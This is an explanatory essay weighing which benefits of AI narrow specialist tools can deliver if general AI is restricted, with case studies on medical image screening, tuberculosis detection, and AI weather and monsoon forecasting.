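# Which benefits of AI narrow specialist tools can deliver, and who loses the rest

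## What counts as a narrow tool, and how a benefit can be sorted

Some AI systems do one job, such as reading chest X-rays, predicting the shape of a protein or playing chess. Others, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, take on almost any task a user types in. The companies that build these general systems hope to create ones that match or beat people at nearly all mental work, and many researchers and campaigners fear what will happen if they succeed. Some of these critics want society to build specialist systems and hold back general ones. That would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. People expect AI to provide everything from new medicines to help with writing a difficult letter, and specialist systems can supply some of these much better than others.

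Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants governments to block smarter-than-human general AI. In chapter 9 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), *Engineering the future*, he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by doing so. He argues that people have barely begun to exploit the AI they already have, and that many of the most capable systems are narrow ones that need little computing power. Nuclear physics already has physicists, he says, and they need better tools. He concedes that cures for disease will take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost".

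### What the claim covers

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without a person's involvement), generality (how many kinds of task it covers and how well it adapts to new ones) and intelligence (capability at mental tasks). A bot that bids in online auctions has only autonomy. A small language model has only generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is highly capable, but only at a single game. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful and also riskier, but Aguirre would forbid only those that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

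Aguirre uses "Tool AI" to mean everything on the near side of that gate that people can keep under control. This includes AlphaGo and similar systems, but also general systems at roughly human level and capable general "oracles" that answer questions and take no action of their own. So "surprisingly little" was never a claim about specialist tools alone. To help support it, Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that language models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. GPT-4 is a general system, so anyone who would forbid it cannot count that growth among the benefits we keep.

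There are therefore two different policies to consider. One is a narrow-only rule, which permits narrow tools and forbids general systems, including those already in use. A narrow tool is an AI system built for one kind of task or one domain, and it must be rebuilt before it can do other work. A general system can do many unrelated tasks on request. Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to supporting a narrow-only rule. Von Wendt wants a strategic shift from general intelligence to powerful narrow AI, and thinks AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, is worth much more to humanity than language models. He admits that humanity might never get all the value of a well-behaved superintelligence this way, and that building many specialist tools may cost more.

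A capability cap, by contrast, permits general systems up to a limit of capability or autonomy and forbids those beyond it. Aguirre proposes roughly this. He would put the heaviest legal liability on systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for weak, narrow or passive ones. To back this up, he would limit computing power to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) behind any model's output, and 10²⁰ per second while the model runs. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or half the cap. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means doubling about every five months. A cap at Aguirre's starting figure would probably constrain new models very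 soon, if it would not already.

A rule that allowed only narrow tools would need a much lower compute threshold than Aguirre's cap, and EU law offers an example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap, but AlphaFold, which by his figures took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is still far below it. A smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it handles many tasks well, and a larger one does not count if it does only a narrow set of tasks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a large model that can only transcribe speech. Someone therefore still has to judge each model by what it can do.

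People lose different benefits under a narrow-only rule and a capability cap. Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's letter into ChatGPT and asks it to explain the letter, repeat the explanation in Polish and draft a polite reply. Under a narrow-only rule, ChatGPT would close. Translation tools would remain, and somebody might build a tool for tenancy letters, but the tenant would have to know that it existed. Under a capability cap, the tenant would notice no change, provided the model was below the limit. The loss would be a product the tenant has never seen, perhaps an agent that would have handled the whole dispute better than a good lawyer.

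Whether that second thing is a loss depends on the baseline. A forgone benefit is a good that people would have had under one policy and do not have, or have later, under another. Compared with what they have today, people lose a good deal under the narrow-only rule and almost nothing under the cap. If the baseline is instead what they would have had later had development continued, they lose something under both, and how much depends on a forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made a forecast for biology that sets this second baseline very high. Aguirre argues that if general AI does have some enormous upside, people can wait until builders know how to make it safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy it, whereas rushing could end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument about humanity as a whole, but people who die before then would miss the benefits.

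### Three questions and three grades

Aguirre's claim is about the total benefit, which is hard to argue about. It is easier to take benefits one at a time and ask the same questions about each.

One way to sort a benefit is to ask whether developers can fix the task in advance, gather data for it and score the answers. They need a score because they train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve that score. Aguirre thinks that with a score, developers can probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. But the condition is strict. Driving looks like one task, and fairly small systems do it fairly reliably, but Aguirre notes that the reliability a car needs takes extensive knowledge of the world. Even plentiful data for a task can leave out rare situations in which a mistake would be fatal.

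Benefits can be sorted by whether the tool's output delivers them directly or later steps hold them back. A fraud detector has done most of its job once it flags the payment. AlphaFold's output is a protein structure, which helps patients only after further work by chemists, clinical trials and regulatory approval. If the later steps consist of waiting to see whether patients recover, a general system may not speed them up much either, and forbidding it would sacrifice little. If they consist of reading, planning and deciding what to try next, a general system might speed up the whole chain.

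The tenant with the letter values breadth itself. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, attribute ChatGPT's rapid spread to its generality and reasonable accuracy, combined with a plain-language interface. A hundred separate tools might match such an assistant task by task and still fail to replace it, because the user would have to know which one to open. Many requests are also one-offs that nobody would build a tool for.

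From the answers each benefit gets a grade, according to how much of it narrow tools can deliver:

- Preserved: developers can fix and score the task, the output brings the benefit (or the remaining steps are ones a general system would not shorten), and breadth does not matter to the people who receive it.
- Partly preserved: narrow tools do a real share of the work, but a general system would add to the benefit or bring it noticeably sooner.
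- Lost: the value lies in the breadth, or nobody can specify the task well enough to train a tool for it.

These grades apply to the narrow-only rule. A cap that allows limited general systems can preserve a benefit that the rule would lose, so it helps to distinguish the two policies. The grades also depend on the baseline. A specialist tool may preserve all the help that patients get from AI today but only part of what a future general system would have given them.

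### Whether specialists hold their lead

Sorting benefits this way means assuming that a specialist tool does its job about as well as a general system would. If it does worse, even a benefit that passes all three questions will be smaller under a rule that allows only narrow tools.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that specialist systems outperform general ones. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from 1997 showing that no single learning method works best on every problem. A method does well on one class of problems by making assumptions that fit that class. They add that a builder with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Tasks can also interfere with each other inside one network,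 because the adjustments that improve performance on one make another worse, a problem researchers call negative transfer. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. They expect that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a protein specialist.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already objected to this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that people with finite memories can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They may well be right about brains, but that does not settle whether a general system will beat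 a specialist at a task such as reading a contract.

The paper's case looks weaker on that more practical matter. "No Free Lunch" covers every possible problem, while the problems people pay to have solved are a small, related family, and skill at one often helps with another. The paper grants that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, and that a general system might match the specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself, as models that route each query to a subset of their parameters already do. It has a better answer to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of the field. It argues that builders will need to know less and less about proteins, but that a system will still gain from concentrating on them. That seems right when budgets are equal, but they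 rarely are. The paper also recommends that the field aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, which a narrow-only rule would forbid.

BloombergGPT shows the effect of an unequal budget. The financial data company Bloomberg presented this language model, which has 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in March 2023. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a training set of 51 per cent financial documents and 49 per cent general text. They wrote that general models could not replace domain-specific ones, and their model beat the existing models they tried on financial tasks by wide margins. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. By July, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, were testing it on the same kinds of task, with no extra training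 and at most a few worked examples in the prompt. They compared its scores with Bloomberg's published ones and with those of small models that other researchers had built, each trained for a single task.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
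| Picking out names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Finding how entities in company filings relate | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering a chain of questions about financial figures | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The others give F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both misses and false alarms.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, the finance model, on every task they shared except picking out names. This was a defeat for specialists, as people often say, but BloombergGPT was a poor example of a narrow tool because nearly half its training text wasn't specific to finance and Bloomberg meant it for a wide range of jobs. It lost to a more general and probably much larger model, and Li and colleagues suspect that size was the reason. The truly narrow tools in the table are the small models, which beat GPT-4 on three of the five rows. They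 did best at labelling, where the categories are fixed in advance. GPT-4 led by 15 points on reasoning through a series of questions, though human experts still scored higher, at 89.4.

A narrow tool can be excellent and still fail when the material changes a little. The small model that picked out names scored 82.7 after training on agreements much like the test documents, but the same type of model scored 17.2 after training on a general collection of text. GPT-4 is an old model, so today's general systems would do better than the scores in the GPT-4 column.

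Hasan and colleagues use the same episode to illustrate a trade-off, which they write as S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β. Here A is accuracy, G is generality and S is simplicity, and a low S means a lot of hidden technical and organisational machinery. The exponents α and β are positive and set the shape of the curve. When both are 1, the formula reduces to A + G = 1 − S. If S is fixed, every gain in generality reduces accuracy, which is the argument for specialist tools. But a developer can also lower S by adding machinery. At S = 0.5, a specialist with generality of 0.1 reaches accuracy of 0.4, while at S = 0.2, a system with generality of 0.3 reaches 0.5 and is better on both measures. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Goldfeder and colleagues can be right about equal budgets while GPT-4 still overtakes a model built for finance. A narrow-only rule would also change the budgets.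 Aguirre predicts in his chapter that companies barred from building ever bigger models would put the money into better and more specialised small ones, so specialist tools under such a rule might be stronger than today's.

### Where the line blurs

Many products are both narrow and general. Morgan Stanley's financial advisers use a tool called Debrief, which turns a client meeting into a summary, a draft email and updated records within about forty seconds. Hasan and colleagues put the old method at thirty minutes. Debrief does one job and looks like a narrow tool to the adviser, but it runs on a general language model from OpenAI. A rule allowing only narrow AI would also ban Debrief if it applied to the underlying model.

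Narrow parts can also add up to something general. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose small expert models, each trained on structured knowledge of one domain, and a lightweight general model that splits up requests and sends the pieces to them. A question about a new drug might go partly to a legal expert and partly to a biochemical one. They expect the combined system to approach the breadth of general AI as its library of specialists grows. Aguirre would accept this as long as people could monitor and control the whole system. A narrow-only rule, however, would exclude the general model, and users would have to split up their requests themselves. Von Wendt worries that interacting narrow AIs could form something like a general one, with goals of its own.

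Aguirre observes that companies already make small specialised models by "distilling" larger ones, which means training the small model to imitate the large one. General systems also write the code for specialist programs, and in biology they have begun to run specialist tools themselves. It is probably fairest to classify such cases by what has to be running when the benefit arrives. By that test, a distilled model that works alone is a narrow tool, but Debrief is not. Even if a rule kept every distilled model in service, it would still shut down the larger models used to make them, and the loss would show up only later, when the tools needed replacing.

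## Reading medical images

The best evidence for narrow tools comes from screening, in which someone looks through thousands of scans of mostly healthy people to find the few who are ill. Screening suits these tools well because the question is the same for every scan, a biopsy or laboratory test later supplies the right answer, and hospitals hold large archives of images to train on. Researchers have also run randomised trials of these tools, which they have done for few other uses of AI.

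### From labelled scans to a threshold

Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, looks for cancer in mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. ScreenPoint trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). These examinations include more than 10,000 cancers labelled using biopsy results. Some labels mark tumours that were visible on a woman's earlier mammogram but that radiologists missed. A program trained on such labels can learn to outperform the radiologists who first read the scans.

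The network takes in the brightness of every point in the image, multiplies and adds those values through many layers, and puts out a number. At the start of training, that number is useless. The training program compares it with the label and adjusts the network so that scans with cancer score slightly higher next time and scans without it slightly lower. After many rounds, the developers test the network on scans it was not trained on, because a network can do well on its training scans by memorising them.

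The result is a risk score. Transpara's runs from 1 to 10, and ScreenPoint calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations receive each score. A 10 means the scan is among the most suspicious, but most women who get one don't have cancer. When Lång and colleagues used the program in Sweden, screening found cancer in about one in 14 women with a score of 10. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the clinic takes further action.

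Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) show in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* that the choice of threshold matters a great deal. They X-rayed 52,835 people aged 15 and over near Kampala, Uganda, in tents beside clinics, markets and transport hubs. A program called qXR scored each image from 0 to 1 for signs of tuberculosis, and people who scored above the threshold gave sputum for a laboratory test. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the program caught an estimated 79.1 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94.8 per cent of people without it (its specificity). Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9 per cent but reduced specificity to 83.6 per cent.

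Suppose 10,000 people come for an X-ray and 80 of them have tuberculosis, which is roughly the rate in the study. Those percentages then work out as follows:

| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 17 | 516 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 8 | 1,627 |

Lowering the threshold finds nine more patients, but the laboratory has to run more than 120 extra tests on healthy people for each one. That may be worthwhile, but only for a programme with spare laboratory capacity. People who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum, so the figures also depend on Sung and colleagues' assumption that one in 1,000 of them had the disease. If the true number were three in 1,000, sensitivity at the lower threshold would be only 74.5 per cent.

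### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every eighteen months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. Many countries are short of breast radiologists and struggle to keep this up. The Swedish trial tested whether Transpara could take over much of the second radiologist's work without more cancers being missed.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in the south-west of the country. After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to one of two groups of equal size. The radiologists knew who was in which group, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara first scored each mammogram. One radiologist then read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.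 For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists saw after first looking at the images without the marks. The radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next round of screening, or within two years of the last. These generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group, 12 per cent lower than the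 1.76 in the control group.

A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. This was a non-inferiority trial, and its designers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The top of the range was 18 per cent, so the method narrowly passed. We can be fairly confident that it is at most slightly worse than two radiologists on this measure, and it may well be better, but the trial did not show that it is better or that the two are equal. Nor did the trial rule out a 15 per cent increase in interval cancers, so someone who thinks saving radiologists' time would not justify that increase could still want a larger trial.

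The rise in detection is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The interval cancer rates imply that over the next two years about 82 more appeared in the AI group and about 93 in the control group. So screening with AI found 76 extra cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some would have surfaced later and at a worse stage, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary.

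This second possibility, overdiagnosis, is most worrying for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of them, compared with 45 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring details. About half of the increase was in high-grade in situ cancers, there was no increase in the lowest grade, and the AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, most of them small. Later rounds of screening should show more clearly how many of the 76 extra cancers were worth finding.

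The saving in labour is much less open to dispute. In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a cut of 44 per cent, and the reduction was nearly the same at the end of the trial. They did not time the radiologists, but they estimate that at 50 examinations an hour the difference comes to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

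Results from elsewhere are mostly similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in Germany's routine programme, in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, detection was about 14 per cent higher with AI support, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review also pools three prospective trials, including the Swedish one, and estimates that 13 per cent more cancers were detected with AI, with a range from 17 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more. It advises against using this estimate because the trials tested different arrangements.

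Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the Swedish trial in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He also pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not follow the women long enough to measure long-term outcomes. It is therefore still reasonable to hope for fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the trial has not shown this.

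### Machines without specialists

In Sweden the tool saves time for specialists who are already there, but screening for tuberculosis often has to happen in places without any. Hindustan Times' *Global TB Report 2026* (2026), citing the annual survey by the World Health Organization (WHO), reports that about 10.6 million people fell ill with the disease in 2025, roughly a quarter of them in India. A portable X-ray machine can go almost anywhere, but it is of little use unless someone can read the images.

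WHO goes further than the Swedish trial did. It has recommended software for tuberculosis screening since 2021, and says programs may read chest X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and older in populations that need screening. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but WHO (2025) kept it in a later guideline. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), from the patient group EATG. Anyone the software flags should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. That test catches false alarms, which makes it easier to do without the radiologist, but it doesn't help patients whom the software misses.

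*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières sent a truck with an X-ray machine around the district. Over about a year, its staff screened 14,739 people with the help of a program called CAD4TB, and the laboratory confirmed tuberculosis in 633 of them, or more than 4%.

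Laboratory capacity limited how well the software could perform. The truck could screen up to 87 people a day, but the city's laboratories could take only 30 samples from those flagged, so the program could refer at most 35 per cent. The team began with a threshold of 25 out of 100, found after two weeks that this sent too many people for testing, and raised it to 28 and later to 32. They calculate that the move from 28 to 32 avoided 402 tests and would have missed seven of 340 cases. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, the program would have missed 88 of the 340, or about a quarter. A program that buys a good tool evidently also needs someone on site to check its settings against real results.

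Narrow tools have a practical advantage in such places. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* notes that these programs can run on a local server without an internet connection, whereas the leading general systems usually run in a distant data centre. In the Ugandan tents, a result typically came within two minutes, while the person was still there.

This speed also explains much of the benefit in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors can prevent much of the harm if they catch it early, but many patients never have the eye examination. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial at an American diabetes centre with patients aged 8 to 21. One group had a retinal photograph taken during their visit, which a program analysed immediately, without an eye doctor. The other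 group got a referral to an eye specialist and some education about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the 83 in the second. The trial shows that far more patients complete an examination when it is available during their visit, not that the program reads retinas better than a specialist.

### General systems as readers of scans

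General AI systems can also read medical images, so a rule that allows only narrow tools might forbid a system that reads them better than the tools it allows. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and several leading general models on diagnosing 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83 per cent right and trainees 45 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30 per cent. About two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51 per cent on the same cases, ahead of the trainees. Both models are now a year or more old, and their successors have probably closed more of the gap with radiologists.

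An exam like this tests a different skill from screening because it covers the whole body and the answer could be almost anything. Transpara would fail it. Hospital radiologists do a lot of this open-ended work. They may look at a chest scan for pneumonia and notice a broken rib or a tumour. A hospital could buy separate tools for the common findings, but developers cannot easily train one for a condition that appears in only a few dozen scans. A good general system would help with the rare conditions that a set of narrow tools leaves out.

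More general AI has less room to improve on specialist tools in screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial program on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. The study suggests that accuracy may be reaching a plateau, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine the software with radiologists. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Some tumours grow after the scan and others barely show on it, which limits how many any reader could find, however intelligent.

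### Missing data, lost skill and missed appointments

The same score can indicate a different chance of tuberculosis in different people. In Uganda, a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had about a 2 per cent chance of testing positive. A woman of 40 or over had the same chance at a score of 0.89, partly because older lungs have more damage from other causes. When Sung and colleagues set separate thresholds by age and sex, sensitivity rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent, without increasing false alarms.

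The software works less well for other groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reports that old tuberculosis scars can cause false alarms, and that the disease can look unusual in people with HIV, which affects how many cases the software catches. In children it often appears as swollen lymph nodes rather than the cavities common in adults, and programs trained on adults may miss it. This is one reason WHO's recommendation starts at age 15. Researchers in the Swedish trial of Transpara collected no data on ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the program works equally well across ethnic groups. A general system would face these problems too, since its builders would need many of the same missing scans.

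Doctors may also lose skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI can highlight them on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion* counts colonoscopy and breast screening among the uses with the strongest evidence of benefit. But Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

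This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. Still, a fall of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, particularly for the Swedish arrangement, which relies on a single radiologist to overrule the program when it is wrong. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of excessive trust during their trial but warn that it could develop over time. Forbidding general systems would not make this problem worse, since a general system that did more of a doctor's job would presumably put more of the doctor's skills at risk.

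The largest loss comes after the scan, when patients do not see a specialist. In the American eye trial, the program found something abnormal in 25 young patients, and nine of them did not see an eye specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda among 275 patients who needed a referral. Of those who heard the program's result immediately, 51.5 per cent went to their appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited for a human grader. Immediate results help, but almost half of the patients who received them still did not go.

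For tuberculosis, Nguyen and colleagues find little evidence so far on whether patients are cured or live longer. *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB* describes a trial under way in Uganda that comes closer to measuring these outcomes by counting the people who start treatment. However, the trial compares two ways of placing the X-ray units and will not isolate what the software adds. A chatbot might explain a result or remind a patient to attend, but so can a nurse or a text message, and neither the chatbot nor the message can supply a bus fare or a course of drugs.

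### Who keeps the benefit

The grade for image screening is therefore "preserved". Narrow tools can already screen images, a general system would not shorten most of the remaining steps by much, and a woman having a mammogram does not need the program that reads it to do anything else. The grade holds even under a fairly optimistic forecast for general AI, because the limits lie largely in the images, laboratories and clinics.

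One group that benefits is people whom screening programmes already invite. If software reads a Swedish woman's mammogram, screening is somewhat more likely to catch any cancer she has, and her health service saves many hours of radiologists' time. The gain is probably larger in places like Tondo or the villages around Kampala, where there is an imaging machine but no specialist, and nobody may read the images without the software. Children under 15 benefit little so far, and people who live far from any X-ray machine don't benefit at all.

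Narrow tools preserve only part of open-ended reading, because they check a scan only for the common conditions that someone has built a tool to find. Under a narrow-only rule, a patient with unexplained symptoms would lose most if none of these tools covered their illness and their hospital had a scanner but no radiologist.

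## Forecasting weather and proposing new materials

Narrow AI tools now forecast weather and predict new materials much faster than older methods did. This brings the benefit much closer for weather than for materials, because a forecast is useful as soon as somebody reads it, while a predicted crystal helps nobody until chemists have made it, engineers have built something with it and a factory can produce it by the tonne.

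### Forecasts from past weather

For decades, forecasters have relied on physics-based models, in which a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, runs one of the best, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It also runs an AI model, AIFS, which contains no such equations and learned entirely from past weather.

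Most of that past weather comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF trains the current version of AIFS on the years 1979 to 2022, then adjusts it on more recent data. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and has to predict the state a few hours later. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, write the error that training tries to reduce roughly as

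L = ‖x(t + Δt) − N(x(t), b(t), θ)‖

Here x(t) is the actual weather at time t, N is the network, b(t) is outside conditions such as sea temperature, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. The time step Δt is often six hours. L is the gap between the actual weather and the network's prediction. To make a forecast, meteorologists give the network today's weather, then feed its prediction back in as the next starting point. With six-hour steps, sixty rounds produce a 15-day forecast.

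Small errors grow as a weather model runs, so forecasters usually run it many times with slight variations. If it rains on Thursday in 20 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 40 per cent.

AIFS became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). It now beats ECMWF's physics-based model, IFS, on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15 per cent lower for forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain, this gives up to a day of extra warning. AIFS is also substantially better at predicting a tropical cyclone's path, but it tends to underestimate the cyclone's strength, which people deciding whether to evacuate also need to know. In winter, outside the tropics, AIFS typically makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large temperature errors than IFS, but ECMWF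 (2026) found that it isn't always better over Europe.

AI weather models also need little energy and computing power to run. The University of Chicago, whose researchers worked on India's monsoon forecasts, reports that AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physics-based forecast. Outlook Business notes that AI weather models can finish in minutes on a single graphics chip, while physics-based ones take thousands of processor hours. These comparisons leave out the energy and computing used in training, but a poor country can download a trained model and run it without owning a supercomputer.

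AIFS works on a coarser grid than IFS, with points 31 kilometres apart instead of 9. This no longer looks like a basic limitation of AI models. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) presents a Google model that predicts rain, surface temperature and cloud for each hour on a grid of about 11 kilometres. The model also takes in satellite images directly, so it can issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six.

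Even this model still starts partly from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that a physics-based model produces from observations. AI models that depend on these estimates can go wrong when the estimates change. After ECMWF altered the soil moisture figures in its analysis, AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) named "rain pox". AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF corrected the figures and retrained AIFS.

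A larger upgrade to the physics-based model in May 2026 made existing versions of AIFS worse, and ECMWF retrained them again on five months of trial data. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperature errors over parts of the Arctic were still 30 per cent higher when measured against the new analysis, though the increase was less evident against real observations. ECMWF (2026) intends to keep both kinds of model.

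Weather forecasting has little need for general AI. A narrow-only rule would permit both the physics-based model and the AI model, and developers can score both against new observations every few hours. A general system might help programmers write better weather models, but it wouldn't have to be running to produce or deliver the forecasts.

### India's monsoon messages

Much of India's farming depends on the summer monsoon, and a farmer who plants after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. Farmers therefore need to know when continuous rain will start in their own district. Until recently, the India Meteorological Department forecast the monsoon's arrival weeks in advance only for Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, and that date has little to do with when the rain starts elsewhere.

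In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly text messages with local forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how their team produced the forecasts in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They combined AIFS with Google's NeuralGCM, which is part physics and part neural network, and added a statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall records.

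The statistical model updates the odds as the season goes on, as any sensible farmer would. In one region at about 18 degrees north, historical averages alone put the chance of the monsoon starting in the week after 26 June at 9 per cent, because by then it has usually started already. If it hasn't, a farmer would expect it soon. The statistical model also takes into account that the monsoon hasn't started, and puts the chance at 42 per cent.

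This standard was hard to beat. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably improve on it, so the team would not have sent out the AI forecasts unblended. Aitken and colleagues compared the blend with the statistical model using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities in a forecast and what happened. For forecasts one week ahead, the blend's score was about 15 per cent better over 2000 to 2024. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted up to four weeks. The gain is modest, and much smaller than one would guess from comparing the blend with historical averages that ignore the season so far.

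The 2025 season was a good test. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and many people expected early rain everywhere. The monsoon then stalled for more than two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues found that forecasts started on 20 May by both AI models had predicted the pause.

Delivering the forecasts went less smoothly. They covered 28 areas, each about 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the rains had already begun, by the team's farming definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude these areas when they score the model, which is a fair way to judge it, but the first message still came too late to help farmers there.

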